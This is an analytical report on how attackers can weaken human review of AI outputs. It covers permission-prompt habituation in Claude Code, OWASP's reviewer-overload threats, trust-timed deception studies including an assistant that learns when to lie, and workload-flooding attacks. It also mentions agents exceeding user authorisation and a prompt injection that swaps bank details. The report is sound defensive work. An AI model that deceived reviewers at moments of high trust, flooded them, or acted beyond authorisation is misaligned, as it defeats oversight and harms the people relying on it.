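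Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. A second post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives the figure as 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either number, so the rise may not be a real trend. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for their approval. Some of these rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that users do object when the question seems worth their time.

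The usual worry about such prompts is habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something that keeps recurring. Someone who has approved fifty harmless commands may approve the next one without reading it. Habituation is also a common explanation for why people click through security warnings in web browsers.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and this rate did not change with session length.

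There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic published them to support making the automated check the default in its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, so testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early, for example by working faster.

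Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that rate, a defender can't tell whether the testers were unwilling to refuse or unable to recognise danger. Substituting the 3% refusal rate of ordinary users gives a rough d′ of 0.8 and a criterion of 1.5. If these estimates are close, the testers were extremely ready to accept commands and much worse than the invoice reviewers in the earlier example at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. A mix of careful answers and answers given without reading the command could produce the same numbers.

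Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harmfulness of actions in sessions that its safety system had already flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the percentages don't measure how common such harm is overall. People also choose which mode to use, and those who choose manual approval may be doing different work. Still, the comparison suggests that people answering approval prompts do let serious harmful actions through.

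### What an approval rate can and cannot show

If most commands are safe, a careful person should approve most of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably are for safe, routine commands. A 97% approval rate therefore doesn't prove that nobody is paying attention. Suppose two users each see 10,000 prompts, 50 of them dangerous, and each refuses 300. Both approve 97%, even if one reads every prompt and the other refuses at random.

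| | Approval rate | Dangerous commands refused (of 50) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who reads every prompt | 97% | 50 | 100% |
| User who refuses at random | 97% | 1 or 2 | About 3% |

The approval rate is the same for both, so a manager who saw only that figure couldn't tell them apart. Automated reviewers approve most requests too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI agent that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and approves around 99% of those it reviews. Boredom can't explain that rate, because software doesn't get bored. Responses to the planted commands in Anthropic's study are much better evidence of inattention than any approval rate, because the experimenters knew which answer was right.

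An approval rate also leaves out every command that runs without a prompt. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands to run automatically. Some of them (5%) allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly the same because a Python script can do almost anything. A user writes such a rule once, and it may cover thousands of later commands. The inventory should list the rule as a separate decision, along with the number of commands it allows through.

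Users who stop approving individual actions can still oversee the agent. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports from separate Anthropic research that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, covering the same research, adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. They may be monitoring the agent instead of approving each action. If so, the inventory needs an entry for this monitoring and a note of which actions finish before anyone could interrupt them.

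### OWASP's "Overwhelming Human in the Loop"

OWASP lists 17 threats to AI agents. One of them, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", covers attacks on systems that depend on human oversight, where the attacker exploits the limits of human thinking or compromises the means by which people and AI interact. The fuller description focuses on systems with many agents, which can produce requests faster than people can consider them. Reviewers who are overloaded with requests and tired from constant decisions then rush approvals and check less carefully.

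OWASP gives three scenarios:

- **Manipulating the interface.** An attacker gains control of the layer between the AI and the person, hides important information and presents decisions in a false context.
- **Overloading the reviewer.** An attacker piles up tasks, complicated choices and artificial deadlines until people approve things in a hurry. This is the flooding attack that the passport gates illustrated earlier.
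- **Undermining trust.** An attacker gradually introduces inconsistencies, so that people become unsure how to validate the AI's decisions and oversee it less effectively.

The interface scenario shows that a defender whose inventory lists only people who can influence the AI's input will miss those who can change what the reviewer sees. At the invoice desk, these might include the company that maintains the review screen, or a supplier whose own description of an invoice appears beside the score.

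OWASP presents these as scenarios and doesn't report how often they happen or how well they work. All three target the reviewer, so the category doesn't cover a false €400 invoice in the routine batch, which nobody reviews. A defender who relied only on this category could protect every individual check and still leave the batch unprotected.

Some of the missing cases appear elsewhere in the OWASP list. In one, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI office assistant reads, and the assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The user trusts the answer and sends the money. In another, a hostile agent passes a fraudulent transaction through several agents with limited powers, and their separate approvals let the transaction avoid a manual check.

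### Serious cases with a routine label

All the estimates so far assume the risk label is right. OWASP recommends automating low-risk decisions so that people can concentrate on the dangerous ones, but this removes the last chance to notice a dangerous case mislabeled as low-risk.

An action can be wrongly labeled routine even without an attacker. Anthropic describes agents that mistook a shared resource for one used only in testing. In another case, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to someone else. Deleting a test resource or cancelling your own job is routine, but the same command aimed at a colleague's work is not, and the text of the command may not show the difference.

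Anthropic therefore sorts Claude Code's actions mostly by what they can affect and whether people can undo them. Reading a file needs no further check. Editing a file inside the project doesn't need one either, because developers can review and reverse the change. Most commands with wider effects go to an automated check, which is meant to assess what a command does rather than how it is worded. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the check has to account for what the script does.

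The change of bank details at the invoice desk takes 20 seconds to process, and software that labels requests by amount would treat it as trivial because the amount is zero. But if the change is fraudulent, every later payment to that supplier will go to the wrong account. If the desk pays the supplier €15,000 a month and the supplier takes two months to complain, the change will have cost €30,000.

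Automated labels can also be wrong. Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, though the true rate could be quite different because the sample is so small. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for example because they had approved something similar earlier. A human clerk can make the same mistake by approving an odd invoice because the last one from that supplier was fine.

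An attacker may also target the "routine" label directly. OWASP describes an attacker who slowly alters the memory of an AI security system until it classifies malicious activity as normal. At the invoice desk, the same AI system scores an invoice and decides whether a person will look at it, so fooling it once both produces the error and removes the check. If the system assesses each invoice separately, an attacker who splits €15,000 into €400 invoices might not have to fool it about the label, because each invoice is routine.

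A defender can include this in the expected loss. If *m* is the chance that a serious case gets a routine label, and nobody checks routine cases, then

chance the error is accepted = *m* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − catch rate)

For the false €15,000 invoice and a catch rate of 80%, this gives:

| Chance of a routine label | Chance the error is accepted | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | €3,000 |
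| 10% | 28% | €4,200 |
| 25% | 40% | €6,000 |
| 50% | 60% | €9,000 |

When a quarter of serious cases get the wrong label, better reviewing has a limited effect. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% would halve the errors that reviewers miss, but would reduce the expected loss only from €6,000 to €4,875. Halving the share of wrong labels instead would reduce it to €4,500. Even perfect reviewers would leave a loss of €3,750, because they would never see the mislabelled cases.

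Few organisations will know their value of *m*. To estimate it, someone has to assess cases from the routine pile from scratch, without seeing the label. Serious cases are rare there, so finding none in a small sample is only weak evidence that *m* is low. If nobody has made this check, the inventory should record the value as unknown, and the defender should calculate the loss for several values instead of leaving *m* at zero.

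## Estimating the damage from attacks timed to trust

The expected-loss formula for the invoice desk gives each error a fixed chance of acceptance, but that chance depends on what the reviewer has seen recently. Someone who caught the AI in an absurd mistake this morning will probably check its next few recommendations more closely than someone who has had a week of good ones. An attacker who can track these changes in trust can time an attack for when the reviewer's trust is high.

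Researchers have tried to estimate how much more damage attackers can do by choosing when to attack. In *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, the position paper discussed earlier, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) built a mathematical model and simulated it. Lu and colleagues tampered with a system that helped people identify birds. *Learning to Lie* gave trivia teams an assistant with software that chose when to deceive them.

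### How the model works

Fan and colleagues give each reviewer a reliance score that changes after every task:

new reliance = *h* × old reliance + (1 − *h*) × latest score

The latest score is how well the reviewer thinks the AI did on the task just finished. The history weight, *h*, sets how much the past counts. If *h* is 0.8, the latest score makes up a fifth of the new reliance score, so one mistake lowers reliance only a little, but reliance recovers slowly after several. If *h* is 0.2, the latest score makes up four fifths, and reliance can change sharply with each case.

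The reviewer then compares the reliance score with a threshold. If the score is at or above it, the reviewer adopts the AI's output, even if an attacker has tampered with it. Otherwise, the reviewer decides alone. Fan and colleagues assume that the attack can fool the AI but never the person, so a reviewer who decides alone makes only their ordinary mistakes.

One measure of the damage is the average loss over all tasks. If a right decision scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1, this average is the share of decisions that go wrong. It includes the ordinary errors of the AI and the reviewer, so a defender has to subtract the loss that would have occurred without the attack. It also weights every task equally, so it may barely change when an attacker succeeds on the one €15,000 invoice they care about.

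### One attack, early or late

Suppose there are ten tasks. The reviewer gets 10% wrong, the AI gets 20% wrong, and an attack always makes the AI wrong. In the simplified formulas, the reviewer stops relying on the AI for the rest of the sequence after a single attack.

| | Expected wrong decisions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides every task | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 0.10 |
| The AI decides every task, with no attack | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 | 0.20 |
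| Attack on the first task, after which the person decides | 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 | 0.19 |
| The AI decides every task, with an attack on the last | 9 × 0.2 + 1 = 2.8 | 0.28 |

The late attack adds 0.08 to the loss the organisation would have had without an attack. The early attack causes one wrong decision but reduces the overall loss by 0.01, because it shifts the other nine tasks to someone more accurate than the AI.

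The early attack benefits the person only if enough tasks remain for them to make up the loss. With nine tasks, the attack would leave the average at exactly 0.20, and with five it would raise the average to 0.28.

This result also depends on the person being more accurate than the AI. Fan and colleagues call this a cautious assumption and admit it doesn't always hold. If it did, the organisation would do best to switch the AI off, as the first row of the table shows. If instead the AI gets 4% of cases wrong and the person gets 20% wrong, the average loss is 0.04 with no attack, 0.14 with a late attack and 0.28 with an early one. The early attack now does the most damage because it makes people stop using a good system.

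A third assumption is that the reviewer never goes back to the AI after an early attack, despite nine clean results. If they go back after working one task alone, the early attack produces 1 + 0.1 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.7 wrong decisions, or 0.27 per task. Waiting until the end then gains the attacker only 0.01 per task, compared with 0.09 in the original calculation. How readily people return to the AI after an attack therefore matters at least as much as the timing.

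### Two attacks

With two attacks, Fan and colleagues do allow for forgiveness, meaning that good results after an attack can restore the reviewer's reliance on the AI. They argue that the attacker should therefore strike at the beginning and the end, leaving time for reliance to recover in between. Their formulas give an average loss of 0.19 for attacks on the first two tasks, 0.27 for the last two, and between 0.29 and 0.35 for the first and last, depending on how quickly the reviewer starts relying on the AI again.

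In these formulas, an attack that immediately follows another has no effect, because the person is already deciding alone. Attacking the last two tasks does slightly less damage than attacking only the last one, because the second attack falls on a task that the person handles, with an error rate of 0.1 instead of the AI's 0.2.

Fan and colleagues then simulate two attacks with specific numbers. Reliance starts at 0.8, the threshold is 0.7 and the history weight is 0.8. The reviewer gives an attacked output a score of 0.3 and a clean one a score of 0.7. After an attack on the first task, the new reliance is

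0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

This equals the threshold, and the AI still decides at exactly 0.7, so an attack on the second task would also succeed. It would lower reliance to 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and only then would the person take over. After that, clean scores of 0.7 raise reliance to 0.636, then 0.649, and to 0.683 by the tenth task, but never all the way back to 0.7.

With these numbers, if the attacker waits after the first attack, clean scores keep reliance at 0.70 through the middle tasks, although Fan and colleagues write that it partly recovers then. The final attack succeeds because the first one never pushed reliance below the threshold.

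Small changes to the inputs have large effects on the estimated loss. The table gives the average loss for several attack plans, with the published inputs and with one input changed at a time. The clean score of 0.85 is the middle of the range that Fan and colleagues use in another simulation.

| Tasks attacked | Published numbers | Attacked score 0.29 instead of 0.30 | Clean score 0.85 instead of 0.70 |
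|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| First | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Last | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| First and second | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Ninth and tenth | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| First and last | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

With the published numbers, attacking the first and last tasks is clearly the attacker's best plan. Lowering the attacked score by 0.01 makes that plan one of the worst, because reliance falls to 0.698 after the first attack and never gets back to 0.7. With a higher clean score, two attacks in a row at the end do as much damage as two spread apart. The difference between one early attack and one late attack also disappears in two of the three columns.

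This model's ranking comes from a few chosen numbers, one of which is exactly on the boundary between two outcomes. A defender shouldn't conclude from it that attackers will space out their attacks, or that a second attack soon after the first is unlikely.

### How many attacks are too many

Fan and colleagues also simulated every number of attacks from zero to ten. They report that two attacks did the most damage, and that further attacks added nothing or reduced the loss because reviewers stopped relying on the AI. The general idea is plausible, since people will soon stop using an AI if they catch it being wrong every time.

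However, the rules as described can't produce this result. A reviewer who relies on the AI gives it a score between 0.7 and 1, and the description makes no exception for attacked tasks. Someone who starts at 0.8 would therefore never fall below the threshold, so every attack would succeed and ten attacks would do the most damage. The simulation presumably had another rule that lowered the score after an attack, but without knowing that rule, a reader can't tell why two attacks did the most damage rather than three or five.

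Fan and colleagues checked how the results changed with the accuracy of the AI, the accuracy of the person and the threshold. Losses were higher when people relied on the AI more readily, and the person's accuracy mattered more than the AI's. Some of this is unrelated to attacks, because the average loss includes ordinary errors, and a person who is right only 20% of the time will make many bad decisions even without an attack. The researchers didn't vary the history weight or the reviewers' scores, even though those numbers determine whether trust recovers.

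### What the model leaves out about workload

Fan and colleagues mention that an attacker might exploit spikes in workload, but their model does not represent workload directly. The closest factor is time sensitivity, which raises reliance when a task is urgent. The timing analysis leaves out this factor, along with the risk term, the person's self-confidence and the complexity of the task.

A busy reviewer may rely on the AI despite doubting it, as some of the time-pressure experiments suggest. Suppose two attacks have lowered reliance to 0.62, below the threshold for a successful attack, and an approaching deadline adds 0.1. Reliance rises back above the threshold to 0.72, and a third attack succeeds even though trust hasn't recovered.

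Extra workload could also increase the damage from an early attack. In the formulas, a person takes over nine tasks after the attack, and their error rate stays at 0.1 however much extra work that involves. If the extra work raised the error rate to 0.3, the average loss from an early attack would be 0.37, compared with 0.28 from a late one. At the invoice desk, suppose a check takes 90 seconds with the AI's help and three minutes without it. If one visible error led the two reviewers to stop using the AI, they could complete only 40 checks an hour while 60 arrive, and the queue would grow.

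### How long people remember an error

The history weight is the least settled number in the model. Fan and colleagues use a low value in their formulas because they believe it better reflects how people behave, but they use 0.8 in the simulation. With a weight of 0.2, one attack would cut reliance from 0.8 to 0.4, and one clean result scored at 0.85 would raise it to 0.76, so the person would decide only one task alone. With a weight of 0.8, reliance falls less after each attack but takes longer to recover.

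Fan and colleagues' later study of persuasive explanations (2026) offers some evidence that the history weight in the model is low. People's trust in each task depended mainly on the explanation in front of them, with little carryover from earlier tasks. Trust fell gradually when people repeatedly noticed misleading explanations, and a run of honest ones restored it. Participants' overall trust in AI was about the same before and after the study, although a sizeable minority trusted it less afterward. However, the study measured trust through ratings, and the history weight concerns what people do.

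People also can't react to an error that they don't know about. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with questions about science, logic and probability. Participants answered the questions, discussed five of them with an adviser, and could then change their answers. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

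When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Reliance started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes, so the assistant didn't have to earn their trust first.

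The first of these experiments comes close to testing a late attack on real people. In one group, an assistant argued for the right answer in four conversations, and participants saw each time that it had been right. With 24 of them, it argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, and they moved towards that answer by about 46 points on the study's measure of confidence. The shift was 23 points among 21 people whose assistant had been right only half the time. A good record therefore seemed to make the final lie more persuasive, although the groups were small. The participants may also have been unusually easy to persuade, because they were all psychology students and the final question was one they had felt unsure about from the start.

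These results limit where the timing models apply, because the models assume that reviewers discover each error quickly. At the invoice desk, discovery can take months. Until then, an attack doesn't reduce reliance, so the attacker has no reason to space out further attempts or wait for trust to recover. In jobs with slow feedback, a defender should worry less about timing and more about a steady stream of undiscovered errors.

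### Attacks meant to make people give up on the AI

The attacker in the bird experiment wanted trust to fall, so visible errors helped. After the five attacks, Lu and colleagues used the ten untouched photographs to measure the damage. They compared attacks on random photographs with attacks on ones that people tend to feel sure about. They also compared pushing the classifier towards a random wrong species with pushing it towards the species least similar to the bird.

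To predict which photographs people would be confident about, the researchers first asked 179 other people to identify 20 birds each without help. If most people agreed on the species, the researchers assumed people would be confident about that photograph. They used these answers to train a second model, which sorted new photographs into high and low confidence with 87% accuracy.

Attacks on the high-confidence photographs reduced trust and reliance more than attacks on random ones, but the evidence is mixed:

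| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust that participants reported at the end | Lower, but not statistically significant (p = 0.07) |
| Share of the last ten answers that matched the classifier's | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| Share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the classifier's answer | No significant difference |

Switching is arguably the most direct measure of reliance, because the matching measure also counts people who had already chosen the right species and ignored the classifier's answer. The difference in matching answers could therefore come partly from differences in participants' first answers. But the switching measure uses only cases where participants initially disagreed with the classifier, so it is noisier and could miss a real effect. Lu and colleagues also tested several outcomes. A standard correction for three tests would require a p-value below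 0.017, and none of these results meets that threshold.

It made no clear difference whether the classifier named a random wrong species or the least similar one. Lu and colleagues suspect that the neural network measures similarity differently from how people judge it. To most people who don't know birds, one wrong species may look about as wrong as another.

### Choosing when to attack, case by case

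Lu and colleagues next designed software that chooses when to attack. They adapted the hidden Markov model by Li and colleagues, in which a person is in one of several hidden states of trust. After each case, the person may move to another state, with probabilities that depend on whether an attack occurred and how confident the person felt. The person's probability of accepting the AI's recommendation depends on their current state.

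The attacker sees only whether the person accepts or rejects each recommendation. The attacker's software uses these choices to update its estimate of the person's trust, then looks two cases ahead to decide whether an attack is worthwhile. In the simulations, the attacker's score rose by 0.5 each time the person rejected a recommendation and fell with each attack to account for drawbacks such as the risk of getting caught.

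In one simulated population, half the people accepted 90% of recommendations on cases they felt sure about, but only 20% if the AI was under attack. An attack on such a case produced 0.7 extra rejections on average, worth 0.35 to the attacker. On cases these people felt unsure about, an attack lowered acceptance only from 80% to 60%, which was worth 0.10. The other half distrusted the AI from the start, and an attack on one of them was worth only 0.05. If each attack costs 0.2, the attacker should strike only when people in the first half feel sure.

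The researchers trained the software on 500 simulated people and tested each attack strategy on groups of 50. The software did about as well as attacking every time when the penalty for each attack was small, and about as well as never attacking when the penalty was very large. At moderate penalties, it beat every alternative they tried, including attacking at random and attacking whenever people were likely to feel sure.

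These tests say less about real reviewers than they seem to:

- In the main test, the simulated people behaved according to the same kind of model that the software used to predict them. The researchers had fitted that model to real participants' choices, but real people would depart from it in ways that the simulated ones couldn't.
- The population of willing and distrustful people had no memory. Their chance of accepting a recommendation depended only on the current case, so an attack couldn't reduce their later trust. The software could gain from finding the willing people and the right cases, but not from following changes in trust.
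- The attacker earned 0.5 for every rejection, even when the person correctly rejected a wrong answer that the attack had just caused. Part of the attacker's measured success was therefore good reviewing.

Lu and colleagues suggest that defenders strengthen the AI on cases that people feel sure about, or plant traps there to detect attackers. This is sensible protection against an attacker who wants people to abandon the system. At the invoice desk, for example, an absurd warning about a well-known supplier would damage trust. But an attacker who wants a wrong output accepted would probably choose cases that reviewers feel unsure about, such as a false invoice for unfamiliar technical services, because reviewers are less likely to notice the error. Protecting only the familiar suppliers would leave those cases exposed.

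### An assistant that learns when to lie

*Learning to Lie* tested an attack that did depend on acceptance. In the study, 25 teams of three university students, each team with an AI assistant, played 25 rounds of trivia. In each round, team members answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and then saw the correct answer.

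Suppose each member of a three-person team has one point to divide and gives 0.4 to the assistant and 0.2 to each person, including themselves. If the assistant and two of the people are right, the team scores 2.4 out of 3. If the same two people are right but the assistant is wrong, the team scores 1.2. A wrong answer from the assistant lowers the team's score more when the team trusts the assistant more.

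For the first ten rounds, the assistant answered honestly and was right 75% of the time. For the remaining 15, it gave whichever answer, right or wrong, would do the most damage over several rounds. When it lied, it tried to back a wrong answer from the team's most accurate member so far, which made the lie look credible. It never gave a wrong answer when all three people were right.

To plan its lies, the assistant needed a forecast of how the team would divide its points. The researchers tried two models:

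- **A model from psychology.** It counts every success and failure so far and gives them different weights. If successes count once and failures twice, for example, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has an expected trust of 0.64. Another wrong answer lowers this to 0.56. The researchers estimated the weights from data and used separate ones for people and the AI.
- **A neural network.** It learned patterns from earlier teams' choices. Its inputs included the round number, who was right, and each member's average accuracy over the last five rounds.

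Both attacks lowered the average score. The drop was statistically significant for the 13 teams that faced the neural network (p < 0.01) but not for the 12 teams that faced the psychological model (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was also significant (p < 0.05).

That difference may be partly due to how the two versions of the assistant planned, so it doesn't prove that the neural network modelled trust better. The version with the psychological model planned to the end of the game and had an extra rule against certain mixes of right and wrong answers, while the version with the neural network planned five rounds ahead and simply tried to minimise the team's score. According to the later conference version of *Learning to Lie*, the psychological model's predictions were nearly as accurate as the neural network's.

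The larger weakness is that no teams played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant for comparison. Instead, the researchers projected each group's score from its first ten rounds and treated any shortfall over the next 15 as damage from the attack. If scores would have fallen anyway because people got tired or chose harder questions, the study overestimates the damage. It underestimates the damage if scores would have risen as teammates learned who knew what.

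The experiment also had no assistant that gave the same number of wrong answers at random, for comparison. An assistant that lies more often will usually lower a team's score, whether or not it times its lies well. The results are good evidence that a hostile assistant can harm a team that discusses every answer, but they don't show how much of the harm came from timing.

Teams did learn to distrust the assistant. Under the neural-network attack, they gave steadily fewer points to the assistant's chosen answer (p < 0.001 for the trend). But this protected them only after they had lost points, even though they saw the right answer after every round. The researchers accept that results in real work are often delayed or ambiguous, and they expect the attack to be largely ineffective in those conditions because it depends on accurate information about performance. Slow feedback would make it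 harder for the attacker to plan, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that it would also keep people from learning to distrust the assistant.

Handing the judgement to another AI system didn't solve the problem. The researchers gave several language models the same histories and asked them to divide the points. The attack lowered every model's score significantly. Scores fell most for two models that reason step by step, partly because those models had scored highest without an attack and so had more room to fall.

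### What each attacker has to know

All these attackers know far more than an ordinary outsider would.

| | Knowledge of the AI | Knowledge of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated timing attack | Complete knowledge of the decision process | Current reliance, the threshold and how both respond to errors |
| Bird experiment | The classifier, its training data, and its inputs and outputs | Which photographs people feel sure about, from a pilot study |
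| Case-by-case attack on simulated people | Enough to control each output | Likely confidence on each case, and every decision to accept or reject |
| Trivia experiment | Full control of the assistant | Which answers each person got right or wrong in every round |

Someone who sends invoices to the desk can see whether their own get paid, but not how the clerks treated everyone else's, so they would struggle to track a reviewer's trust from case to case. The company that runs the review software, an employee with access to the decision log, or an intruder who has stolen it could do so easily. Logs that link named reviewers to accepted and rejected recommendations therefore need the same protection as other security records. The desk should also avoid giving outsiders quick, detailed reasons for each rejection, although honest suppliers need enough information to correct their mistakes.

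Defenders can use the same information. *Adjust for Trust* tested an AI assistant that showed users arguments against its answer when their current trust was high and arguments for it when their trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%, which suggests that short-term changes in trust can be measured well enough to act on. However, a defender who collects these measurements also creates a record that an attacker would want.

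Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the timing model, the bird experiment or the trivia experiment by October 2026. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, a follow-up by Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), is about using language models to spot a hostile assistant and doesn't repeat the attack with new teams. The recent human studies by Jones and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues add evidence about how trust changes, but neither included an attacker who chose when to act.

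To make a rough estimate of its exposure, an organisation needs the error rates of the AI and of unaided reviewers on similar cases at a normal workload. It also needs to check, for example in the decision log, whether reviewers accept fewer recommendations after they learn of an AI error, and how many cases pass before they return to normal. If they recover within a few cases, early and late attacks do similar damage, and the ordinary catch rate is a reasonable basis for the estimate. If they avoid the AI for weeks, the estimate also has to cover the harm from working without it, including the backlog. If reviewers rarely learn about errors, the defender should assume that they will trust the AI as much during every later attack as during the first.

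## Estimating the damage from attacks that create workload

An attacker who times an attack to a reviewer's trust in the AI system has to know something about that reviewer. Adding to reviewers' workload takes less knowledge, because the attacker only has to learn which cases the system passes to people and then cause more of them.

### Making the AI unsure instead of wrong

Tag and colleagues call this a "dual denial of decision" attack because it can use up both computing capacity and people's time. As at the passport gates, the attacker lowers the model's confidence in an answer that may well be correct, so a person has to work on a case that should not have needed human attention.

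The idea extends an earlier attack on computers, the sponge attack, which feeds a model inputs designed to take as much computation as possible, usually without changing the model's answer. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), the researchers who introduced these inputs increased energy use and response time about 30-fold on language models whose internals they knew. They also tested a commercial translation service, and Tag and colleagues report that its response time rose from one millisecond to six seconds. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who controls part of a model's training can make the model slower on every later input.

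Ordinary flooding is cruder, since it just sends more requests than a system can handle.

| | Number of requests | What runs out | Would a limit on requests stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flooding | Far above normal | Network or computing capacity | Often |
| Sponge attack | Can stay normal | Computing time and energy | Probably not |
| Dual denial of decision | Can stay normal | Reviewers' time, and sometimes computing capacity too | Probably not |

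An organisation can add computers fairly easily but can't add trained reviewers as quickly, so Tag and colleagues focus on systems in which a person makes the final decision.

One of their scenarios involves software that helps doctors read medical images. An attack lowers the software's confidence in its diagnosis and makes it highlight the wrong parts of the image. The doctor examines irrelevant areas, orders unnecessary tests and perhaps calls in a colleague whom other patients need. The low confidence may also lead to a worse decision. A doctor used to seeing high confidence might doubt a correct first impression, or pursue the wrong tests while the patient loses treatment time.

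Tag and colleagues didn't test this on people or estimate how much longer a doctor would take, so a defender can't get a damage figure from the scenario.

There is more evidence for the technical half of the attack. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) manipulated models' uncertainty estimates without trying to change their answers. They define an "underconfidence attack", which raises the estimate, and note that it could give a doctor unnecessary work, but they tested only the opposite attack, which makes a model look more certain than it should. Their results show that an attacker can change these estimates, but not how easily they could be raised enough to trigger a deferral.

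In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that send each case to whichever model or expert should handle it best. One attack sends cases to the wrong place, and another sends them to an expert the attacker chooses, who might be an accomplice paid per case. Montreuil and colleagues tested the attacks on standard benchmarks and developed a training method that makes the routing harder to manipulate. Such benchmarks can measure how many cases are misrouted, but not how an expert is affected by receiving too many.

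### What sixteen extra checks an hour would do

At the invoice desk, two reviewers can complete 80 individual checks an hour and normally receive 60. Queues form well before the desk reaches its limit, because invoices arrive at uneven intervals and some take longer to check than others.

A standard queueing model gives a rough estimate of the wait. It assumes that invoices arrive at random, that checking times vary randomly around their average (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), and that both reviewers draw from one queue. With two reviewers, the formula is

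mean wait = average checking time × *u*² ÷ (1 − *u*²)

where *u* is utilisation. On a normal day, *u* is 0.75 and a check takes 1.5 minutes, so the mean wait is 1.5 × 0.5625 ÷ 0.4375, or about two minutes. The table shows what happens as an attacker makes some of the 540 routine invoices look uncertain.

| Routine invoices made uncertain, per hour | Individual checks per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait |
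|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 68 | 85% | 4 minutes |
| 12 | 72 | 90% | 6 minutes |
| 16 | 76 | 95% | 14 minutes |
| 18 | 78 | 97.5% | 29 minutes |
| 20 or more | 80 or more | 100% or more | Keeps growing |

Sixteen invoices are only about 3% of the routine ones, but they make the mean wait seven times as long. Two more would add more waiting time than the first sixteen did. A manager who sees the wait go from two minutes to four may think the desk is coping, even though it has already lost 40% of its spare capacity.

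The waits in the table are long-run averages. At 76 checks an hour, the queue would take most of a working day to get close to the 14-minute average, so a one-hour attack would cause shorter waits. Real checking times also probably vary less than the model assumes. If every check took exactly 90 seconds, the waits would be roughly half as long. But an attacker who sends the uncertain invoices in a burst could cause longer waits than those in the table.

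An outsider usually can't alter other suppliers' invoices, so they would have to send sixteen of their own every hour. This would raise the total number of invoices by less than 3% but the number of individual checks by 27%, so the desk is much more likely to notice the attack if it counts deferred invoices separately.

Even that count can miss an attack that makes cases slower to check without adding more of them. Suppose the desk still gets 60 individual checks an hour, but 16 of them take three minutes because the paperwork is long and confusing. The average check now takes 114 seconds, and utilisation is again 95%. Under the same assumptions, the mean wait is nearly 18 minutes, although the number of deferred invoices hasn't changed. Such an attack is the closest human equivalent of a sponge attack. To detect it, the desk would have to record how long checks take as well as how many there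 are.

The shared queue also gives some protection. If invoices were assigned to individual reviewers instead, each reviewer would normally get 30 an hour and could complete 40. An attacker who could direct cases to one reviewer, as in the targeted attack by Montreuil and colleagues, would need only ten extra invoices an hour to use up that person's spare capacity, while the other reviewer's workload stayed normal.

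### When more work arrives than people can do

Suppose the attacker makes about 7% of routine invoices uncertain, or 40 an hour. The reviewers now receive 100 checks an hour and can complete 80. Unless the desk has quotas or extra staff, either the queue grows or the reviewers speed up.

If they keep taking 90 seconds over each invoice, the backlog grows by about 20 an hour and reaches 160 by the end of an eight-hour day. Even if the attack stops overnight, the desk will still receive its usual 60 checks an hour the next morning, so it can reduce the backlog by only 20 an hour. Clearing it takes another full day, so one day of attack causes two days of late payments.

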